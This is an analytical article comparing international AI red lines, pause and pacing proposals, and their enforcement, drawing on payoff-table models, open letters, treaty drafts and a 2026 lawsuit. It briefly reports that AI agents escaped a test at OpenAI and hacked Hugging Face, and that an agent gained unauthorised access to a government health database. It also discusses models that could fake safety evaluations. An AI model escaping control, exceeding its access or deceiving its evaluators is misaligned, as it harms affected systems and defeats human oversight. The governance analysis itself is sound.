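# International red lines against dangerous AI capabilities: design, enforcement and comparison with pause proposals

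## What red lines, pauses and pacing are

An international red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that governments agree on in advance and that no developer or state may cross under any circumstances. Most proposals come from a worry that AI systems could help people build weapons of mass destruction or escape human control. An early list of red lines, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. Under the statement, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about any of this.

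Other people would rather slow or halt the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Still others want companies to continue development under safety rules that tighten as the models improve. The three camps use each other's terms, and "red line" has no settled meaning. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed 166 experts and defined a red line as a set of model capabilities that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, applies the term instead to prohibited uses and behaviours, as does the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments. The two definitions require different evidence.

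### Four things a red line can forbid

Some red lines forbid a **use** of AI. A ban on letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons restricts what a military does, but not what developers build. To know that a state had broken the ban, an inspector would have to examine the command system to see which machine outputs feed into a launch order and whether an officer can still refuse. Testing the AI model would not help, since the same model may also be used for permitted tasks such as drafting memos.

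A red line on a **behaviour** applies to what the system does, regardless of who asked for it. The usual example is copying itself without permission. The evidence is an event, such as an unauthorised copy of the model running on a machine, along with the log of how it got there. The OECD-hosted essay describes self-copying as fairly easy to define for this reason, and power-seeking as much harder. Its trial definition of power-seeking is an action that gives the system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which would seem to cover an AI agent that installs useful software.

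The essay also argues that developers should have to prove before release that their systems will not cross the line, as the operator of a nuclear plant must. A clean test record is not enough, because people search hard for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and keep finding them. The essay says that developers of today's language models probably could not supply this proof. If so, a behaviour line with this burden of proof would keep current models off the market, which is a much bigger demand than the phrase "red line" suggests.

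A red line on a **capability** forbids a system that *can* do a certain thing, even if it never does. For example, it might forbid models that can give real help with a biological weapon. Testers could remove a model's safeguards, give it to one group of novices, give a second group only the ordinary internet, and compare how far each gets with harmless stand-in tasks. A large difference would show that the model had crossed the line. A small difference would be weaker evidence that it had not, since the testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do. Someone also has to decide how much help is too much, and for whom, because even a good textbook gives a novice some help.

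Whether a company has crossed a red line can depend on whether the line is worded to cover behaviour or capability. A company that trains its model to refuse every question about pathogens has respected a behaviour line. It may still have broken a capability line, because anyone who steals the model and removes the refusals can get the knowledge. A capability threshold, in the sense used by Schuett and colleagues, falls between the two because it lets the company proceed if its safeguards are good enough.

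Finally, a red line can cap an **input**, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and by the length of the training run gives an estimate. An Nvidia H100, a common reference chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Ten thousand of them running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they ran can calculate an upper limit on the total without seeing the model.

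Some proposals to limit compute, including a draft treaty against superintelligence, set the cap as a number of operations. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but it is an imprecise measure of capability. Better training methods can achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed cap allows stronger models over time. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system is unacceptably dangerous.

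### Pausing, pacing and scaling under conditions

Much of the 2026 debate about the speed of AI development concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term in *When AI builds itself* for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and writes that this has not happened yet. A partial version is well under way. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, while people still chose most of the research directions.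 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in a report commissioned by Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI help, with "substantial uncertainty". According to Salvaggio, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders have little to check the estimate against.

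Recursive self-improvement matters to every proposal for a limit, because faster progress leaves less time between the first worrying test result and a breach of the limit. It also makes the wording of existing red lines harder to apply. The IDAIS statement forbids self-improvement without "explicit human approval and assistance", but an engineer who approves a thousand lines of AI-written training code without reading them might meet that condition as worded.

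A **pause** is a halt to training or developing AI systems beyond a stated level. It can run for a fixed time, like the six months an open letter requested in 2023, or until certain conditions hold. **Pacing** means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) insists that pacing is different from a pause. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but does not want training to halt. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives. Under that definition, a five-year ban on anything stronger than today's models would count as pacing, though most people would call it a pause.

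*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), puts pausing, pacing and racing on one scale. In its model, each of two firms chooses a development speed between zero, which is pausing, and one, which is racing. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed between the two, and firms that pace eventually match it. If capabilities are already ahead of safety, the firms may pause until safety catches up, so a pause can be one stage of pacing. In the model, AI systems already too capable for existing safeguards remain dangerous during a pause.

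**Scaling under conditions** is the policy that slows AI development the least. Companies train ever larger models as fast as they can, but each time a model reaches a capability threshold, they must have certain safeguards in place or stop until they do. A company's own rules of this kind are often called a responsible scaling policy.

Red lines can be ranked with pauses and pacing by how much AI development each would stop, although red lines do not set a speed for it.

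| Position | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Red line on a use | One application | All development |
| Scaling under conditions | Work on models that lack the required safeguards | Everything else, at full speed |
| Red line on a behaviour or capability | Any system that crosses the line | Everything else, at full speed |
| Pacing | Nothing outright | All frontier development, more slowly |
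| Pause | All development above the stated level | Use of existing models and work below that level |

A cap on compute could go almost anywhere in the table, depending on where it is set. A cap far above the largest training run to date stops nothing for now, while one at the size of that run halts further growth in scale, which comes close to a pause. A capability line can also move down the table if the forbidden ability turns up as a by-product of general training and developers cannot remove it, because they then cannot build anything stronger without crossing the line. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) addresses the last two rows, calling a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable while arguing for a slowdown.

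### Why it is hard to hold back alone

Many people who build AI systems would like the option to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to help develop the tools for doing so, and says that every company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this pressure with a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability, which is weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. A state that pauses alone therefore loses security for as long as its rival continues. But the formula leaves out dangers that both sides share, so the race it predicts follows almost directly from its assumptions.

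A table of payoffs shows how much depends on those shared dangers. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic argument. Two sides, A and B, each choose to hold back or race. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma (invented numbers) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

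For this to be a dilemma, both sides must prefer joint restraint to a joint race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which joint restraint is worse in any single round, since two reckless players earn 2 each and two careful players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 each, while two reckless players can expect 68 each before accounting for the chance that their recklessness ruins them. Joint restraint is better only if that chance exceeds about 13 percent. A player who thinks the risk is lower has no reason to want an agreement in that game, however well designed.

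Suppose a side that races alone risks losing control of what it builds and being harmed by it, so that its payoff in the first table falls from 5 to 2 while the other numbers stay the same.

| Assurance game (invented numbers) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by holding back if B does, but still does better by racing if B races. Both sides holding back and both sides racing are stable outcomes, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Verification, or checking compliance, can therefore make holding back A's best move without any threat of punishment, for example through inspections that raise A's confidence in B's restraint from 40 to 90 percent.

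In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspections achieve nothing without penalties. If A had proof that B had shut down its data centres, A would still get 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. Suppose that inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a side that races, and that it then loses *F* as a penalty. Racing against a side that holds back now brings 5 − *dF* on average, so holding back is better once *dF* is more than 2. The less likely inspectors are to catch a breach, the larger the penalty must be. If they catch half of all breaches, it must be more than 4, which exceeds the 3 that each side gets from joint restraint.

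It is hard to tell which game the real parties are playing, and scholars of arms races had the same trouble. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races between states both ways in 1978. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are close to level and fear losing the lead more than they fear catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of this. As they come to see loss of control as worse, the situation becomes an assurance game, and eventually both pause without needing any promise from the other. In a further case, which neither of the tables above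 includes, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, though they think it is growing. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a model of firms that care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. The firms race when risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, and in between either can happen. So disagreement about whether a deal could hold is largely disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

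The parties' statements about themselves are weak evidence of whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A player in an assurance game would have that preference, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also have every reason to claim it.

### Five questions to ask of any proposal

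Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The payoff tables add two more questions, how compliance is checked and how violations are penalized. All five questions also apply to red lines, pacing plans and company policies.

1. **What triggers it?** The trigger may be a use, a behaviour, a test result or an amount of compute. Someone must be able to observe it early enough to act.
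2. **Who judges?** A company that tests its own model has money riding on the result, and a rival government may want to find a breach. Conflicts of interest were among the main difficulties that the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues saw in any system of thresholds.
3. **How do the parties check compliance?** They might count chips, or place embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, inside each company, as Amodei proposes. Speed matters as well as accuracy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat.
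4. **What follows a breach?** The answer could be a fine, the loss of a market, sabotage, or simply that the other side starts racing again. A proposal that names no consequence is betting that the parties are in an assurance game.
5. **When does it end?** A red line in the strict sense never does, though a compute cap needs revising as training methods improve. A pause needs either a date or a condition for lifting it, and somebody with the authority to declare that the condition holds. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects to pauses on just this point, fearing that development would resume later from a worse position.

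## The 2023 pause letter and later calls to prohibit superintelligence

### Six months in 2023

The first pause proposal to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

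During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. Companies could keep selling the models they already had, and most AI research would continue.

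Kahn (2023), reporting for *Fortune*, counted more than 1,100 signatories at the letter's launch, and by August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 31,810. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The prominent signatories also included three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, but nobody who ran DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the letter lacked the agreement of the people who would have had to carry out the pause.

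None of those labs paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in April 2023 that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If so, OpenAI may have met the letter's literal terms for part of the six months without slowing down. A ban on large training runs does little to slow a lab that is between runs, because the lab can keep buying chips and improving its methods. A year later the institute observed that companies had instead made "vast investments in infrastructure" to train even larger models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Musk's company SpaceX now develops frontier models too.

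Nine days after the letter, the institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023). Critics had complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute replied that training compute was a good proxy and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not suggest a figure. It conceded that building the institutions it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that companies would use the pause to coordinate and that the pause would create the political will for the remaining work.

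### From a fixed pause to a conditional ban

Some people thought the letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, wanted an indefinite halt because learning to align such a system might take decades. Later proposals moved towards his position and addressed governments rather than labs. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty under which states would ban AI development above an agreed amount of compute. They would also negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the ban, protect whistleblowers and rehearse responses to an AI emergency.

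PauseAI (2024), a protest movement that began in the Netherlands two months after the letter, proposed specific limits. Its treaty would forbid training any general AI system with more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. On the assumptions in the earlier example, 10,000 H100 chips would reach that compute limit in about 29 days. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would also have to approve smaller training runs, and PauseAI suggests that this requirement could start at one billion parameters. Models of that size can run on a phone, so the agency would have to review many harmless projects along with the few dangerous ones.

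PauseAI would lift the ban only for systems that developers can guarantee are safe, and only under strong democratic control. It accepts that this might never happen. If nobody can solve the problem of aligning such systems, it writes, "we should never allow training of such systems". Its proposed pause is therefore a red line that might be permanent.

The Future of Life Institute's much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control of the result, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the first signatories ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President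 Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute's main website showed 134,015 signatures in August 2026, although the statement's own page had shown 71,390 a month earlier.

The table puts the five design questions to the letter and the statement, with PauseAI's treaty for comparison.

| Question | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | PauseAI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
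| What triggers it? | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence | Training above set limits on size, compute or expected capability |
| Who judges? | Nobody for the pause itself; outside experts for the safety protocols | Scientists and the public, with no body to speak for either | An international agency |
| How do the parties check compliance? | No method, though the pause should be "verifiable" | No method | Chip tracking, energy monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers |
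| What follows a breach? | A government moratorium if the labs fail to pause | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| When does it end? | After six months or more | When there is both scientific consensus and public buy-in | When developers can guarantee safety, and possibly never |

The blanks in the middle column are partly due to length, since a short public appeal can't be as detailed as a treaty. The trigger is a more serious problem, because labs train larger general models and only then find out what they can do. An inspector who waited for a system that outperforms everyone would find the breach after it had happened, possibly too late to reverse it. A workable ban therefore needs a threshold well short of superintelligence, such as a compute cap. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, have written a draft treaty that tries to set one.

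Even the definition of superintelligence varies. On the statement's page, it means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". In Hardin's announcement, it means AI that can outperform all humans at "most" of them. A system that beat every expert at mathematics, programming and law but could not run a school might meet Hardin's definition but not the statement's.

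Russell, who signed, denies that the statement asks for "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures in a technology that could cause human extinction. His description is fair in that the prohibition can end. But "broad consensus" would be hard to reach because experts disagree so much about AI, and a large dissenting minority could keep the prohibition in force for decades. The requirement for public buy-in goes beyond safety, since the public could reject a superintelligence that every scientist thought was safe.

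### The calls of 2026

By 2026 Andrea Miotti, who wrote the 2023 treaty draft, was running the campaign group ControlAI. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an article for the magazine *Persuasion*, Miotti (2026) argues that engineers do not know how their AI models work because they grow them from data rather than writing them line by line. He sees no technical solution in sight that would keep people in control of something far more capable than they are. Even if a scientist found one, he argues, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it. He concludes that only an international prohibition would be enough.

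Under Miotti's plan, the United States would first ban superintelligence at home, then build a group of countries that do the same and check on each other. He compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, which people also thought was politically impossible, and points out that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks because that record concerns only the use of nuclear weapons, and several more countries built them after 1945. A superintelligence treaty with the same record would have failed, because Miotti argues that building superintelligence is already the disaster.

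In early September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and Britain sought to ban superintelligent AI. Two weeks later, Miotti (2026) urged governments in *TIME* to act rather than wait for "another warning shot", in an article titled *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. One such warning had come in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models.

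The day after Miotti's article, the Future of Life Institute's president, Aguirre (2026), issued *Statement*, a list of demands more specific than the institute's 2025 statement. He wants every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He also specifies penalties for breaches, which the 2025 statement does not. Executives would face criminal liability if their systems caused significant harm, and companies that could not meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the country's market. Any government with a large market could do this without waiting for a treaty.

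On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. This request is broader than a ban on superintelligence and, on its face, broader than the 2023 letter, which did not cover models up to GPT-4's level.

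The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the practices the nonprofits call unlawful. Much of their argument in the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) consists of the companies' own warnings. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a US securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

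These quotations show that the executives believe the risk is real, which makes it awkward for them to deny it in court, but they do not show that building the models breaks a law. The plaintiffs' list of recent incidents, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, is closer to what courts usually deal with, but a judge could respond with an order about security that does not restrict development. As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. If the plaintiffs won, they would have an enforceable court order, which the open letters lack, though it would bind only these companies.

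### What to do with the time

Amodei thinks that calls for a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn how to align powerful AI would, he writes, have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that this has changed. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and an extra year or two spent on them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. (His own plan would use slower development rather than a halt to gain that time.)

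This account is plausible for laboratory research in 2023 but less convincing for everything else in the letter. Setting up a regulator, working out how to count chips and training inspectors did not require a more capable model to study, and governments that had started in 2023 would be better able to check compliance with an agreement now. The letter's weakness was that six months was too short for this work, as the institute admitted.

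A lab could also use Amodei's reasoning to keep putting off a slowdown, because next year's models will always be better research subjects than this year's. To answer this, he has to argue that today's models are good enough to learn from and that much stronger ones may be too dangerous to wait for. The Hugging Face attack supports both claims, since the agents pursued targets that nobody had given them and did little lasting damage. Amodei also led one of the companies that a pause in 2023 would have stopped, which does not make him wrong but is a reason to want the same judgement from people with less to lose.

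The objection is much weaker against a conditional ban. If nobody uses a six-month pause to reduce the dangers, they remain when development resumes. Under the 2025 statement, development would not resume until scientists agreed that it was safe, so wasted years would prolong the ban without making its end more dangerous. The longer ban would still delay or prevent medical and scientific advances. The statement also includes no research programme, so it is unclear who would do the work needed to reach that consensus.

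### Whether developers would leap ahead afterwards

Another worry is that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. Chip factories would keep running and researchers would keep finding better training methods during the pause, so every lab could then train a model far more capable than its last.

The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's stock of chips doubles every year, and that better methods also double what each chip can achieve every year. The lab's effective computing power then grows fourfold a year. After a six-month pause, it could train a model with twice the effective compute of its last one, which is an ordinary step between generations. After a three-year pause, it could use 64 times as much. Without the pause, the lab would have reached that level through several intermediate models, with a chance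 to test each one and learn from its failures.

Even so, the pause would not make the 64-fold model arrive any earlier. Researchers would lose the intermediate models, and how much that matters depends on how much they would learn from them. If Amodei is right about the value of studying capable models, the loss matters a good deal.

A pause could also limit the improvements in chips and algorithms that developers accumulate while it lasts. PauseAI suggests restricting improvements in chips and the publication of more efficient training algorithms, and thinks governments could suppress the algorithms by the means they use against illegal pornography. Suppressing algorithms would be hard to do well, since the same algorithm might train a cancer-screening tool, and it would not affect methods that a lab kept secret. It would be simpler to end the pause gradually, raising the permitted compute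 by a factor of two or three at a time, with tests between increases. The 2023 letter included neither safeguard, though a six-month pause would hardly have needed them.

AI research by AI systems makes the problem worse than it was in 2023. A lab that stopped training new models could still use its existing ones to develop better training methods, and would end the pause with more ideas than its human staff could have produced alone. Aguirre's demand for a halt to recursive self-improvement would address this if it covered research as well as training runs.

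Some opponents of a pause expect AI progress to stall afterwards rather than leap ahead. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI now advances quickly mainly because investors keep putting in more money. If a pause interrupted that progress, investors would be scared off and an "AI winter" would follow, in which the field would advance only through slow improvements in chips. wolajacy thinks this would be a tragedy, because never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

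The two predictions cannot both hold for the same pause, because investors who have withdrawn would not pay for stockpiles of chips. In a pause of a few months, a stockpile seems more likely, because data centres already under construction would still open. An open-ended ban would give investors little reason to build more. The leap is therefore mainly a danger for pauses of one or several years with a known end date, because companies could prepare for that date.

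### States outside the pause

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute answered the fear that other countries would take the lead by saying that six months "is not long enough" for them to catch up. This holds only if the leading labs are more than six months ahead, and it does not support a prohibition without an end date. The institute also argued that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. That amounts to saying that the parties are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if the others do, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will not agree.

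PauseAI wants individual countries to pause immediately, but concedes that none will risk its competitive position for long while others carry on. It therefore proposes a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign. If the treaty needed all those signatures to take effect, any one government could block it.

Miotti's plan does not need every country's consent. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia in the United States. A group that included Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States could refuse to supply countries outside it and could also impose sanctions on them. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much power as small cities. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United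 Arab Emirates using free satellite images. In the payoff tables, cutting off an outsider's chips reduces its gain from racing, much as a penalty would.

However, an export ban does not remove the chips that an outsider already owns. Miotti also expects that, within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could allow projects too small to monitor to build superintelligence. He offers this as a reason to hurry, but it also means that chip controls would work for only a limited time, while the prohibition has to last until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely.

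*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies more bluntly that some nations might be reckless enough to go ahead, so a ban would need real monitoring and strict enforcement. This leaves open how much force the other nations would use, and against whom. Of all these efforts, the California lawsuit is the most exposed to holdouts abroad, since a judge there could halt five American companies but leave every foreign developer free to continue. Swenson notes that President Trump favours rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China, so his administration would have reason to oppose such an order.

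### What the polls can and cannot show

Campaigners often answer political doubts by pointing to public opinion. PauseAI says that 64 to 69 percent of Americans support a pause. The Future of Life Institute released a national US poll alongside its 2025 statement. In that poll, 64 percent wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent supported robust regulation of AI, and only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development.

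The institute's then president, Max Tegmark, concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent from 100. But the remaining 95 percent include people with no opinion and people who would be content with modest rules, so the figure is weak evidence of support for a ban. The 64 percent figure is better evidence because it concerns superintelligence directly and matches the statement's condition about scientific consensus. However, the organisation that published it was campaigning for the prohibition at the time.

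We learn even less from support for *slower* development. People who think AI is moving too fast might want anything from a month of safety tests before each release to a worldwide prohibition. Somebody worried about jobs or about children using chatbots could give the same answer without having thought about superintelligence. The answer also doesn't show whether people would accept the consequences of a ban. An effective ban would need inspections of data centres and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and it might delay new medicines. A pollster would have to describe these consequences, and ask whether people would still want the ban if China did not join, before a government could rely on the result.

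Under the 2025 statement, public opinion would also help decide when the prohibition ends, but the signatories set no percentage for "strong public buy-in" and do not say which countries' citizens count. A poll of Americans could not show that people elsewhere had agreed to superintelligence. A government eager to build it could also commission its own poll with more favorable wording.

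## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

### The Beijing statement

A ban on superintelligence would prohibit one kind of system, regardless of its intended use. Supporters of red lines want to prohibit a list of specific dangers and leave the rest of AI development alone. The International Dialogues on AI Safety set out five red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024: self-copying and self-improvement, power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception.

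Some of the wording is stricter than those labels suggest. IDAIS treats building a new AI system "of similar or greater abilities" as a form of self-copying, so a model that trained its own successor without approval would cross the line even if it never copied itself. The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception are capability lines, since they forbid any system that is *able* to do these things. The deception line also protects the other four by ruling out any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross them. Tests for weapons or hacking abilities are of little use if the model can fake the results.

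To enforce the lines, governments would first register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability, for which the scientists gave no figures. International auditors would then examine how each country regulates AI, rather than the models themselves, and only countries whose rules met a common standard would have access to global markets. Similarly, the US aviation regulator assesses other countries' aviation safety authorities, and airlines from a country whose authority falls short cannot add flights to the United States.

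Under this scheme, a country with lax rules would lose foreign customers for all its AI companies, including the careful ones, which would then have a reason to lobby for stricter rules at home. But the penalty would hurt a small exporter far more than the United States or China, which have huge home markets and build most of the frontier models. It also wouldn't affect models that a company never sells. A lab could keep its best model in-house and use it to design better ones, which is what the first red line is about.

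The scientists put the burden of proof on developers but would accept "rigorous empirical evaluations" as well as mathematical proofs. A developer could therefore satisfy them with good enough tests, which is a lower bar than the one in the OECD-hosted essay.

### The call of September 2025

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the Global Call on 22 September 2025, at the start of a session of the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed by then, including 10 Nobel laureates, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). More than 300 have now signed, along with more than 90 organisations.

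The signatories include influential people at AI labs, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Their employers did not sign, but the Chinese AI developer Z.ai did. Several prominent Chinese academics also signed as individuals, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The 2023 pause letter had less support from lab staff this senior.

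The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is four short paragraphs long and names no specific prohibitions. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers give ten examples in the supporting material, but add that the campaign does not endorse any specific line. The campaign leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

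Six of the examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* restrict how people use AI. They would forbid:

- letting AI decide on a nuclear launch
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI systems that pose as human
- AI-generated child sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children
- manipulating whole populations with AI that is more persuasive than any human expert

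The organisers class the other four as limits on AI behaviour. Three would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, the deployment of systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction, and any system "capable of replicating or significantly improving" itself without explicit human authorisation. The fourth would forbid developing any system that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

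The last two examples go further than they first appear to. The self-improvement example depends on what a system can do, so it is a capability line in the terms used earlier. The shutdown example, read literally, would seem to rule out any model that the public can download, since nobody can switch off every copy. Z.ai has released many of its models for download. Its signature is consistent with those releases because the campaign endorses none of the examples, but it might not sign a treaty that included the shutdown example.

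A future treaty would rest on a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body, set up by the member states, to oversee the treaty. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and impose "severe penalties", which the organisers do not specify. An international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check that the systems comply. The plan does not cover how to revise a red line as the technology changes.

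The plan is also less ambitious than the deadline, because even if every step had gone to schedule, 2026 would have ended with the start of treaty negotiations rather than with working red lines. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them more fully at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations on a treaty or a group of willing governments would launch them.

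### The deadline and a narrower demand

On 7 September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, took up the idea in a speech to the Human Rights Council. "At a minimum", he wants the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines, with independent verification (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). This group is much smaller than the UN's membership and overlaps with the chip-making countries in Miotti's plan. One of those chip-making countries, Taiwan, is not a UN member, so a purely UN process would leave it out.

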